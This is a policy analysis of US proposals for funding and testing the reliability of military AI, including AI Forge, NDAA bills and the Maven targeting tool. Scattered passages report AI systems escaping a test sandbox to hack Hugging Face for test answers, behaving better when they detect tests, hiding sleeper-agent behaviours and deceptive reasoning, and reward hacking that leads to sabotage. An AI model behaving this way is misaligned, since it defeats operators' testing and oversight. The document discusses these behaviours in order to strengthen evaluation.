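The main rules and proposals compare as follows:

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover a tool like Maven? | Measurable threshold | Who checks | Waivers and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
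| Law of war | Yes, through its users | None | Commanders and lawyers, then investigators | No waiver of distinction |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not | None | Senior officials | Deputy secretary, for urgent need |
| Responsible AI tenets | Yes | None | Mainly project teams | Not binding |
| Coons-Reed bill | Unclear | Better than supervised systems, for one exception | Research under secretary and test office | Updated legal review, in a conflict |
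| Gillibrand bill | Yes | None | Under secretary or higher | Late notice to Congress |
| House section 1513 | Yes | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |

The most useful law would combine the coverage in the House text, the Senate's role for the independent test office, and a requirement to state an acceptable error rate for each use. Congress need not choose the rates itself, since a single figure would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. A written rate for each use would let the test office report whether a tool had met it.

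### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a motion to begin debate on the Senate's own bill had failed, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. Democrats opposed the motion because of the Iran war and total spending, not the AI provisions that their own members had written.

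Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections for the Congress that begins in January, which made the timetable harder to meet. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes total defence spending as the most difficult dispute, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran. The bill was still unfinished in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon planned to spend the month seeking further powers for a new autonomous warfare command.

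If the House and Senate agree on a final text before the session ends on 3 January, the incident-reporting measure has a good chance of surviving, because both versions include something similar. The outcome on human oversight is harder to predict, because the Senate version would write detailed requirements into law, while the House version would have the Pentagon revise its own policy. Any bill that has not become law when the session ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the sponsors are Democrats and would find the next Congress friendlier, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

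## The proposals for a national reliability programme

The NDAA can require the Pentagon to test its AI and can authorise spending on that work, but the money comes from separate appropriations acts. Congress has not created or funded a national programme on the reliability of military AI. The nearest equivalent is AI Forge, a research programme launched in 2026 by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. A senator, two staff of an AI company, a think tank and an advocacy group have made proposals that overlap with it, but none has said how much theirs should cost.

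### AI Forge

AI Forge began as one line in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan recommended a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness against attack, led by DARPA with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on the main problems. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university applicants, sets out 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness, which DARPA intends to update every six months.

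Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does. Many current methods show only that some feature of an image correlated with the model's answer. One AI Forge challenge is to find the internal mechanism that caused the answer and to predict how it will behave under stress. A method that did this might reveal that the model in the earlier example had learned to detect fuel tankers instead of launchers, even if the testers had no pictures of tankers parked on their own.

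DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques for getting AI to carry out human intent reliably. One challenge is to design tests that credibly predict how an agent will perform in the field. DARPA accepts that today's benchmarks do not do this, partly because capable agents can learn that they are in a test. It wants testers to disrupt the agent's surroundings during a task, look for deception, and estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. For example, testers might cut off a targeting agent's radar feed halfway through a task and give it a false report. The results would become evidence in an assurance case.

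Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working under deliberate attack. One challenge is protecting models that keep learning from new data after deployment. An enemy could feed such a model false examples a few at a time, so researchers would need ways to distinguish poisoned data from an ordinary change in conditions, and to remove the bad examples without retraining the whole model. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. That is debatable for targeting, because a model that changes every day has no fixed version for a tester to approve.

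A Governing Council, with DARPA as lead and NSF as co-lead, chooses the projects. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) describes two advisory boards. Frontier AI companies sit on one and contribute computing power and access to their models. The other represents national security agencies, which contribute problems and data. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition and negotiates the contracts.

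The companies therefore help to define research into faults in their own products. They know those products best, but they have a reason to avoid topics that could embarrass them or delay a sale. The publication rules offer some protection against this bias. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says universities should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so that a rival company, another government agency or an independent evaluator could use and check them.

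NSF says AI Forge's working hypothesis is that shared early-stage research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Better evidence could speed up adoption, but it could also show that a tool is unfit for use. If sponsors judge AI Forge mainly by how much AI the agencies adopt, they may undervalue research that finds tools unfit.

Neither DARPA nor NSF has published a total budget. The programme manager's letter to universities, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (Marge, 2026), describes projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, which covered labour and overheads but not computing. One project at the cap for each of the 15 challenges would cost $22.5 million, and two such rounds a year would cost $45 million. The actual figure may well be lower,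 since DARPA told universities to expect "several" awards.

Nearly 130 universities and other academic institutions responded to DARPA's first request for information, which closed on 22 June. By late August the first round had closed to applications, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the programme had no active projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page still listed no awards in late October. Universities that missed the first round can apply to a later one, because the organisers plan a new round about every six months.

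Even successful projects will leave work for the Pentagon. They have to qualify as fundamental research, which is normally unclassified and open to publication. National laboratories and federally funded research centres cannot take part. A university team might invent a way to catch the tanker mistake, but people with security clearances would still have to apply it to the models and data inside Maven. None of the 15 challenges deals specifically with outdated target records like the one at Minab.

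### Proposals for more research and testing

In July 2025, the month the AI Action Plan was released, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2026 defence bill that would have required DARPA to begin similar research within 90 days of enactment. The amendment, titled *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense* in the Congressional Record, would have covered ways to assess a model's reliability before deployment, analyse its internal workings and detect hidden behaviour that could compromise a mission.

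Schatz's proposal also covered the security of the computers that run the models, including physical tampering and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. DARPA would have had to report to Congress within a year and share its findings with other scientists unless they were classified or could harm national security. AI Forge also publishes its results, but it is based on an executive plan, so the administration could end it without changing a law.

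The amendment did not specify an amount of funding, so DARPA would probably have had to pay for the work from its existing budget. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available for a vote without scheduling one. The president signed the final act on 18 December 2025, and none of its provisions on AI reliability, described earlier, orders DARPA to do this research. If the act had included the amendment, DARPA's report to Congress would be due in December 2026.

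*Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, by Judd Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg, published in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, sets out a broader plan. Its first step is for the government to pay directly for alignment research that companies neglect, as it has done for cryptography. The article does not specify an agency to run this programme, a budget or a deadline. Rosenblatt is chief executive and Berg a research director of AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and could compete for the money.

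Rosenblatt and Berg's second step is to require such research in the Pentagon's major AI contracts. Suppliers would have to devote computing power to interpretability, to shutdown procedures that a model cannot evade, to keeping a model's objectives stable over time, and to removing "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. This could bring in substantial resources without a new agency. They note that the Pentagon was negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Spending 5% of one $200 million contract on alignment would provide $10 million, enough for six AI Forge projects at the first-round cap.

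A commercial model's developers can examine it most easily, which is a good reason to use contracts. But a supplier could relabel ordinary product development as alignment research, so the contract would have to define alignment research and specify who can see the results. The third step, special zones for AI research on federal land with alignment requirements from the start, is harder to assess because the article doesn't specify those requirements. The Pentagon has not announced a programme based on the three steps.

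CNAS's *Off Target*, published in March 2026, gives more attention to testing. It recommends that NSF, DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, fund alignment research that developers are unlikely to finance. It also recommends creating realistic copies of national security systems to test models in, like the simulated networks on which cyber defenders practise. The defence AI institutes under section 224 could host some of this work.

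In one kind of test it proposes, a red team (people who play the adversary) would act as a model working against its operators. The team would get the access such a model might have, for example to email or code repositories, and look for ways to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. This would show how much damage a bad model could do before somebody noticed, whereas most accuracy tests measure whether a model gives right answers. Testing for such damage matters more for agents than for image-recognition software that only draws boxes on a screen.

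CNAS also wants agencies to support independent evaluators and to consider buying from at least two developers. A second model could then check the first, if they do not share the same faults. The paper gives no total cost or deadline, and agencies do not have to follow its recommendations. AI Forge covers part of the research, and the MYSTIC DEPOT request for a shared testing system covers part of the infrastructure. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on AI safety, supported the paper. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its publications.

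ARI made its case in August 2026, after two models broke out of their test environment during an OpenAI security test. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the policy analyst Aaron Dorshow, urges Congress to create and fund programmes in assurance science, the research needed to find and manage the risks of AI systems. Dorshow says Congress should build on AI Forge, but he gives no figure for the additional money.

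Dorshow suggests that Congress first pass the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 3 December 2025. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to run prize competitions for interpretability and robustness against attack. Prizes reward results without officials having to choose the best method in advance, but a small university team still has to pay for its work before it can win. The programme would also be outside the Pentagon. PolicySoup listed the bill as still in committee around the start of September, and it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

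### The $3 billion proposal

The largest sum proposed in this debate, $3 billion, would go to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department initiative that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, rather than to a reliability programme. *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (Washington Examiner, 2026) calls for the money and cites the Hugging Face incident. Its author, Suresh Garimella, is president of the University of Arizona and chairs a subcommittee that advises the department on the mission.

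Garimella wants Congress to provide the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for fiscal 2027, and at least $3 billion a year from fiscal 2028. The money would pay for research teams and for connecting supercomputers, laboratories and data. He says the mission would build in security and validation from the start, but does not assign them a share of the budget.

In October the Energy Department gave $159 million to 12 Genesis Mission projects, an average of about $13 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. They include work on fusion energy, rare-earth elements and RNA. One project will use AI to help verify scientific software, which is different from verifying AI. Some of the methods may be useful to the Pentagon, but the $3 billion should not be counted as a proposed budget for military reliability.

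The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who would run it | Amount | Timetable | Who could use the results | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | No published total; first-round cap of $1.5 million a project | One-year projects, new rounds about every six months | Anyone, under open licences | Running, no announced awards |
| Schatz amendment | DARPA | None named | Start in 90 days, report in a year | Other scientists, unless classified or sensitive | Not in the 2026 act |
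| Rosenblatt and Berg | Government and Pentagon contractors | None named | None | Not specified | No programme based on it |
| CNAS | Research and national security agencies | None named | None | Mainly government buyers and evaluators | Partly covered by AI Forge |
| ARI | Federal programmes that Congress would choose | None named | None | Public and private users of AI | Suggested first bill in committee |
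| Garimella | Energy Department | $1.2 billion, then at least $3 billion a year | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 | Laboratories, universities and industry | Existing science programme, larger budget proposed |

### Spending on military AI

Budget figures for military AI come from three stages that are easy to confuse. The president requests money, Congress authorises programmes, and Congress then appropriates the funds, often in different amounts. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, but the amount spent may differ.

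The request for fiscal 2027 is much larger. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", all of it mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide outside the yearly appropriations acts. This category is also broader than the 2026 line, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate the growth in spending on AI.

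More than half of the $102.5 billion is for an initiative called Drone Dominance. Its $53.6 billion includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics such as leased sites and shipping containers. Another $4.5 billion would pay for software and controls that let autonomous systems work together, and for some testing. The remaining $4.3 billion is mainly for people, exercises and support.

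This probably makes up most of the widely quoted request of roughly $54 billion for autonomous warfare. Puresource News reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon unit that took over its earlier mass-drone programme, with about $1 billion of that in the ordinary budget. That would be about 240 times the group's initial allocation for fiscal 2026, which Puresource News puts at $225.9 million, but much of the new money would buy equipment that involves little AI.

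A further $46 billion is for computing infrastructure that the government would largely own. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* give smaller figures that probably cover parts of the same plan, so adding the three together would count some of the money twice.

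None of the four budget lines under this heading is specifically for AI assurance. One of them, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", might include some, but its details are classified. Another provides $500 million for projects that include AI-written intelligence reports, the kind of work in which the error about the Chinese ship spread. In contrast, the same document's section on the Golden Dome missile-defence system lists realistic testing of all components as one purpose of the funding.

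| Item | Fiscal year | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | 2026 | $13.4 billion | Request |
| Drone Dominance | 2027 | $53.6 billion | Request |
| AI computing infrastructure | 2027 | $46.0 billion | Request |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2027 | $2.4 billion | Request |
| AI pace-setting projects | 2027 | $500 million | Request |
| Operational test office | 2026 | $336.1 million | Enacted |
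| Operational test office | 2027 | $112.4 million | Request |

### Spending on reliability and testing

The Pentagon does not publish a total for what it spends on making AI reliable. Ordinary grant programmes fund some of the research. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project at five universities to combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, so that AI draws more dependable conclusions from uncertain data. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as a single AI Forge project at the first-round cap. The researchers plan to try their software on autonomous systems and emergency response, not on target nomination.

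Testing costs are also spread across many budgets, because the armed services pay for most tests within individual programmes. The clearest figure is for the operational test office, although its work covers much more than AI. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the office's account at $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million, as enacted, in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $112.4 million, about $2 for every $1,000 it requested for Drone Dominance.

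The type of account also affects whether a team can keep testing a model. Congress generally provides separate money for research and testing, for procurement, and for operations and maintenance. This suits a missile, which engineers develop before the services buy and maintain it. A targeting model may go through all three stages at once, because its supplier keeps changing it while units use it. A team could have research money to test the first version but no money it can use to test an update 12 weeks later. Since fiscal 2021 Congress has let some software programmes pay for all this work from a single budget category. This makes repeated testing easier to fund but does not guarantee that anyone will do it.

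A new research programme would not make up for a smaller test office. The office would lose about $224 million under the proposed cut, enough to fund 149 AI Forge projects at the first-round cap, which is far more than DARPA seems to have planned. But those projects would develop methods that might be useful in a year or more, while the office examines systems that the armed forces are about to use.

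## The argument for dedicated defence funding, premise by premise

Advocates of public funding for military AI reliability rarely set out their whole argument in one place. ARI stresses the failure of the market, CNAS the growing importance of trust, and Rosenblatt and Berg the competition with China. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has shown that the AI tools now used in targeting are reliable enough for the work they do.
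2. Missing science and too little capacity for testing are a main cause.
3. Companies will not supply the missing work on their own.
4. Public money can produce usable results in time.
5. A separate budget line would do this better than a required share of each AI contract.
6. The gain would outweigh the cost, including any delay in fielding new tools.

Therefore, Congress should give the Pentagon a dedicated budget for reliability research and testing.

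If each of the six premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. That might still justify a small programme, because governments fund research knowing that much of it will fail. Some premises also matter less than others. For example, if a separate budget line were no better than contract terms, Congress could still get the work done through contracts.

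### Whether anyone has shown the tools to be reliable

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable. Its definition of reliability closely matches the engineering definition, but the Pentagon has not published the conditions or a failure count for Maven.

The Pentagon may have classified test results. But in March, with the Iran campaign under way, its innovation unit was still asking companies for a system that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Individual programmes could have good evidence, so the premise is safest if limited to public evidence. Members of Congress with access to classified tests could check whether it holds for those too.

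Defenders of the tools reply that software need only be more accurate than the human process it replaces. This is often a sensible standard. If analysts are wrong about 5% of targets and software about 2%, waiting for a 0.1% error rate would mean more wrong nominations in the meantime. But testers would have to measure both error rates, and the Pentagon has published neither for Iran, so the tools have not been publicly shown to meet this standard either.

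In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones, so engineers should hold AI to the kind of limits they apply to other safety-critical technology. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who distinguished the risk to each individual from societal risk, which concerns single events that kill many people.

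That distinction matters for targeting because one model may serve many headquarters. Suppose the headquarters in a war together make 10,000 nominations a day and get 1% wrong. If the mistakes are independent, as those of separate analysts might be, most days will bring between 80 and 120 errors. Now suppose they all use software that makes no errors on 19 days out of 20 but gets 20% of nominations wrong on the remaining day, after a faulty update. The average is still 1%, but 2,000 errors occur in a single day, perhaps before anyone notices the pattern.

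Khlaaf and Myers West also give an example of fixed limits, called safety integrity levels, which grade a safeguard by how often it works when needed. The lowest level requires success at least 90% of the time, and the highest requires more than 99.99%. In targeting, human review is the safeguard against a false nomination. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the better of the two rates in the earlier example, would not reach the lowest level. Two independent teams that each caught 80% would reach it, because together they would catch 96%.

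A fixed limit could keep a worse human process in use while engineers try to meet the limit. A better rule would require the tool to beat the people it replaces on each important kind of site, and also to stay below a fixed limit for failures that affect many sites at once.

### Whether research would fix what went wrong

There is a much stronger case that missing science is a main cause of the lack of evidence about the tools than that it is a main cause of the wrong strikes themselves. Existing benchmarks do not reliably predict how an agent will perform in the field, and established test methods are poorly suited to agents. Kane and Chaudhry add that when the Pentagon approved more suppliers for its most secret networks, it did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal staff to match.

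The administration has accepted the goal but has not secured the money. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability and officials to plan an AI test range, but makes both "subject to the availability of appropriations". Kane and Chaudhry say the memorandum identified no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding to it. They are right about the funding, but the memorandum does assign parts of the job, although it puts no single office in charge of the whole. For example, it gave the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods.

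Wrong strikes are a different matter. At Minab the known causes were an outdated record, haste and a review that planners chose to skip. A complete theory of neural networks would not have linked the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting database. Sorting the problems described so far by their likely remedies shows how much of the work is not research:

| Problem | Likely remedy | Does it need new science? |
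|---|---|---|
| Target records that systems do not share | Engineers to link databases and compare dates | No |
| Commanders who skip optional reviews | Orders, staff and time | No |
| No trials with local images, decoys or jammed links | Test ranges and cleared data | Mostly not |
| Updates that arrive faster than tests | Automated comparison of versions | Partly |
| Wrong objectives hidden by good scores | Better test cases and ways to inspect models | Partly |
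| Models that behave better when tested | Tests that models cannot recognise | Yes |

Advocates can reply that research might help even with old records. One of the challenges in DARPA's AI Forge programme is to build models that detect when a task exceeds their competence and pause for guidance when the stakes are high. Such a model might have flagged a football pitch at a site recorded as a barracks, but only if somebody had given it a recent image as well as the record. Another challenge is to keep a verifiable history of an AI system, so users know what is running and what has changed since the last version. Similar histories for target records would be useful, but keeping them is mainly a job for database engineers.

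There is also disagreement about which science to fund. AI Forge devotes a third of its challenges to interpretability, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that regulators should put real-world performance first, because interpretability remains poorly standardised for complex models. For software that recognises vehicles, a commander would probably learn more from testing it on images from a hundred new sites than from an explanation of its internal workings. If a language model can detect that it is being tested, its behaviour may mislead the tester, so studying its internal workings is more valuable.

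The premise is therefore strongest if most of the money goes to testing. A budget that funded only university research would not address the known causes of the Minab strike.

### Why companies might not do the work

ARI calls assurance science a collective good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a method for finding hidden objectives would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $3 million to each of eight suppliers. Together they would gain $24 million, but no supplier would pay $10 million to gain $3 million, especially if its rivals could use the published result for free. They could split the cost at $1.25 million each, but each would prefer the others to pay.

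Military conditions make the incentive weaker still. DARPA says the research challenges lack immediate commercial payoff, which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA has an interest in saying this because it justifies its own programme, but the claim is plausible, since few civilian customers need a model that works while an enemy jams its connection. Commercial training can also conflict with military needs. CNAS points out that developers have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas an armed force may need a model that withholds secrets from people without clearance and helps to deceive an enemy, but never deceives its own operators.

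The obvious objection is that reliable AI is easier to sell, and that AI companies already pay for alignment research. Much of CNAS's evidence comes from these companies. Anthropic's researchers showed that hidden harmful behaviour could survive standard safety training. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can also become more inclined to deceive and sabotage elsewhere, and the researchers found that this happened less when developers told the model during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable. Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable than some badly behaved predecessors and misbehaved less often.

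Rosenblatt and Berg inadvertently strengthen this objection. They argue that alignment research makes AI more capable and that most major laboratories have adopted its techniques. The *Media & writing* page of AE Studio, where both men work, summarises a July 2026 article that likewise says winning the AI race and making AI safe are the same problem. The page also mentions joint research with Anthropic. If alignment always improved the product, companies would have a strong reason to fund it themselves.

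The two claims are compatible only if some alignment research becomes profitable quickly and some does not. Companies would then adopt the profitable techniques and neglect work whose benefits are distant, hard for customers to see or specific to war. CNAS describes this pressure on developers, who know that poor alignment could eventually limit the use of their products. But hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible signs of having the best model, so developers struggle to divert scarce researchers and computing power from that competition to problems that may arise later.

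Even with generous private spending, a buyer would find it hard to judge from the outside whether a developer had done enough. A company can fund excellent research and still be a poor judge of its own model, so independent evaluation is the work companies are least able to supply.

The government could also change firms' incentives instead of paying for the research. CNAS (2026) recommends shaping AI markets so that firms bear the costs and receive the benefits of safety. The Pentagon could do this by refusing to buy a targeting tool without an independently measured error rate, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to improve it. Currently, however, the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January makes the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of release a "primary procurement criterion". The Pentagon is therefore causing some of the market's failure, and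 could correct that part without a research programme.

### Whether results would arrive in time

An AI Forge project lasts up to a year. A developer that releases a model every 12 weeks would release about four more in that time, so a study of one model's faults could be out of date before it is published. DARPA revises its challenges every six months, which keeps the research questions current but does not produce results sooner.

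Methods can outlast the models researchers develop them on. Testers can reuse a collection of desert images, a jammed network or a way of planting false nominations in a queue, as long as suppliers have not trained their models on the answers. Some trials with people could also start soon. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026) notes that military service academies are among the eligible universities, so a team could test a new screen or warning on cadets within a project's one-year term.

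DARPA's history gives mixed evidence. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which began in 2012, used mathematical proof to show that critical software met its specification. In 2015 it gave professional hackers access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system, and they failed to reach the flight controls from there. This was a clear success, but with conventional software, whose rules engineers can write down and check. Similar methods could protect the software around a neural network, such as a filter that blocks any nomination without a recent image, but they could not prove that the network recognises launchers.

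Work on neural networks themselves has produced less certain results. Another DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, began around 2020 and released open-source tools for testing defences. In August 2026 ARI still described robustness against attack as unsolved. Even so, the tools may have been worth the money, because a force that cannot prevent an attack can at least use them to measure its effects.

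*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) shows that DARPA has been asking similar questions since at least 2019, when it requested proposals for AI that could cope with unexpected changes in its surroundings. In 2021 DARPA wanted vehicles and drone swarms to respond to events that nobody predicted at design time, and in 2022 it wanted AI trustworthy enough for surveillance and command. The requests contain no results, so the repetition could mean that earlier programmes failed or that each solved part of a very hard problem.

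Rosenblatt and Berg cite public funding of cryptography as a precedent but do not say what it achieved. The best example is probably the Advanced Encryption Standard. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new cipher. They attacked one another's designs in public, and NIST chose one of the 15 candidates, and it became the US standard in 2001. Public money and open criticism produced a cipher that companies and governments could use.

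The process took about four years, for a problem that was much easier to define. A cipher has an exact specification and can stay the same for decades, while a targeting model changes repeatedly and has to work despite weather, decoys and new equipment. The precedent is a better argument for funding open competitions and shared tests than for expecting a lasting solution.

The history of cryptography also shows why it matters who sets the tests. In 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after reports that the agency had built a weakness into it. The NSA is expert at finding flaws, but it can also gain by keeping them secret. NSPM-11 now gives the NSA's director a leading role in writing test methods for national security AI, which is a good reason to have someone else review them.

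ARI cites two broader precedents: research spending by the US National Institutes of Health, which it says increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment, and the Human Genome Project, which it credits with creating a public resource for later discoveries. Both suggest that public research can add to private work. But patent counts do not measure accident prevention, and the genome project had a fixed object to map. For targeting, public money would probably produce better tests fairly soon, while research into how models reason might take years or fail.

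### A separate budget or a share of each contract

If suppliers had to spend 5% of each contract on reliability, as in the earlier example, eight $200 million contracts would provide $80 million. That could exceed the cost of AI Forge, and the amount would grow as the Pentagon bought more AI. But the funding would end if the contracts did. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that the Pentagon's supply chain designation ended Anthropic's $200 million contract. Any reliability research funded by that contract would have ended too, or needed another source of money.

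Under President Biden, the government tested frontier models through NIST on a voluntary basis. The Trump administration has leaned towards using contracts. Its memo, NSPM-11, brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

Contracts have an advantage in expertise because the developer has the model's weights, its training records and the engineers who built it, while a university team may see only the model's answers. CNAS stresses that a fault introduced in training can be hard to detect afterwards, even with full access to the finished model, so evaluators also need to know how the developer trained it. A contract can require the developer to share that knowledge, which evaluators with a separate budget cannot buy if the developer refuses.

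However, badly written contract terms could make a model less safe. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can sometimes find a plan to deceive or ignore instructions in that text. If the Pentagon rejected any model that wrote out such a plan, developers might train their models not to write it, and evaluators would lose the warning while the fault remained. CNAS warns against this mistake. It would be safer for contracts to reward access and disclosure than to require that evaluators find no such plans.

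A separate budget can make evaluation more independent, but it would change little if, for example, the office that runs Maven also controlled the money for evaluating Maven. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier AI. These centres work closely with the government but don't sell AI models. Because they cannot take part in AI Forge, appointing them would help keep the people who assess methods separate from those who invent them.

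Dedicated funding would avoid some duplication. If a good set of decoy images costs $5 million, eight suppliers that each make their own instead of sharing one will spend $40 million in total, and the Pentagon will not be able to compare their results. Some duplication is still worth paying for, because a second, independently designed test may catch faults that the first misses.

The main danger of a separate programme is that everyone else will leave reliability to it. A targeting project manager who is short of time may cut a trial, assuming that the national programme has already dealt with the problem, even though it may never have seen that project's data or users. A separate funding line is also easy to cut, as the proposed reduction in the operational test office's budget shows.

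Rosenblatt and Berg propose both dedicated funding and contract requirements, and the two are largely compatible. Congress could pay separately for shared research, test ranges and independent evaluators, while contracts require access to the model and correction of faults. Each targeting project would still have to pay for its own trials and pass them before use. The argument for a separate budget is therefore sound for work that benefits many projects, but weak for testing a particular tool in a particular war.

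### The case for speed

Hegseth and his supporters believe the United States is in a race that it could lose by being careful. "In modern warfare, the fastest innovator will be the winner," he said in a speech quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*. Under his January strategy, officials must measure how quickly they deploy and update AI, weigh risks "as if we were at war", and remove obstacles from processes that include testing and certification.

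The argument for fielding AI early is serious. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt. Field use can reveal faults that no laboratory tester would have thought to look for, as it did when soldiers at the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that changing weather was affecting an algorithm. A force that waited for complete evidence before fielding AI might never get the experience needed to produce that evidence.

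Delay can also harm civilians. NSPM-11 says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them, and if a new model is more accurate, each week of waiting causes avoidable errors. Suppose a force makes 340 nominations a day with a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and fully testing its replacement takes eight weeks. If the new model is wrong 4% of the time, waiting adds about 190 wrong nominations over that period. If it is wrong 8% of the time, using it immediately adds about 570. In this example, immediate use causes fewer wrong nominations on average if the chance that the new model is worse is below 25%.

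This calculation assumes that staff must either use the model immediately or wait for the full test. They could instead reject a bad model after a day of automated tests on stored cases. They could run a more promising one beside the old model on live data without acting on its nominations, which would provide much of the field experience that Hegseth wants. Fewer bad models would then reach the full test, which would still be necessary to see how reviewers respond to a new model.

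Learning quickly also requires finding out about mistakes. Under the January strategy, future funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. Usage is a poor guide to reliability, because people may use a tool heavily even if it produces thousands of false nominations. The staff who struck the school in Minab were using Maven. If the mission measures included wrong nominations and missed targets, the strategy would be much closer to what its critics want.

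A common reply to the case for speed is that people do not use tools they distrust. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing a model's evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a system when nobody has established how it fails. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Helen Toner of Georgetown University told reporters that the military is more cautious about new technology than the public thinks, because commanders also want to avoid hitting the wrong target.

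Maven's history does not fit this reply well. Its users roughly doubled between January and September 2026 without any published error rate, and some staff at Central Command relied on it too heavily. The greater danger for a popular tool may be that people use it without testing it. That is still a good reason to test, but advocates of speed cannot conclude from it that better tests will lead to faster adoption.

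It is also unclear how much time the Pentagon has gained by removing obstacles. Kane and Chaudhry write that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but they do not establish why. The delay shows that a project can be late even when officials can waive many of the rules.

### The iron triangle

Project managers use the term "iron triangle" for a choice between speed, cost and capability, in which a programme can do well on at most two. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* argues that, for AI, reliability replaces cost in the triangle. The Pentagon can buy a year's access to a frontier model for about $200 million and use it for thousands of tasks, so cost matters less than it does for a fleet of aircraft. In ARI's view, the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability over reliability.

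The triangle is a useful warning but an unreliable rule. ARI's main example, the F-35 fighter, arguably did badly on all three of the original measures, so giving up one goal evidently does not guarantee the other two. Deliveries in 2024 were an average of 238 days late, even though the Pentagon had paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars to speed them up. Cost also still matters for AI, because images from hundreds of sites, trained reviewers and realistic exercises are expensive even if a subscription is cheap.

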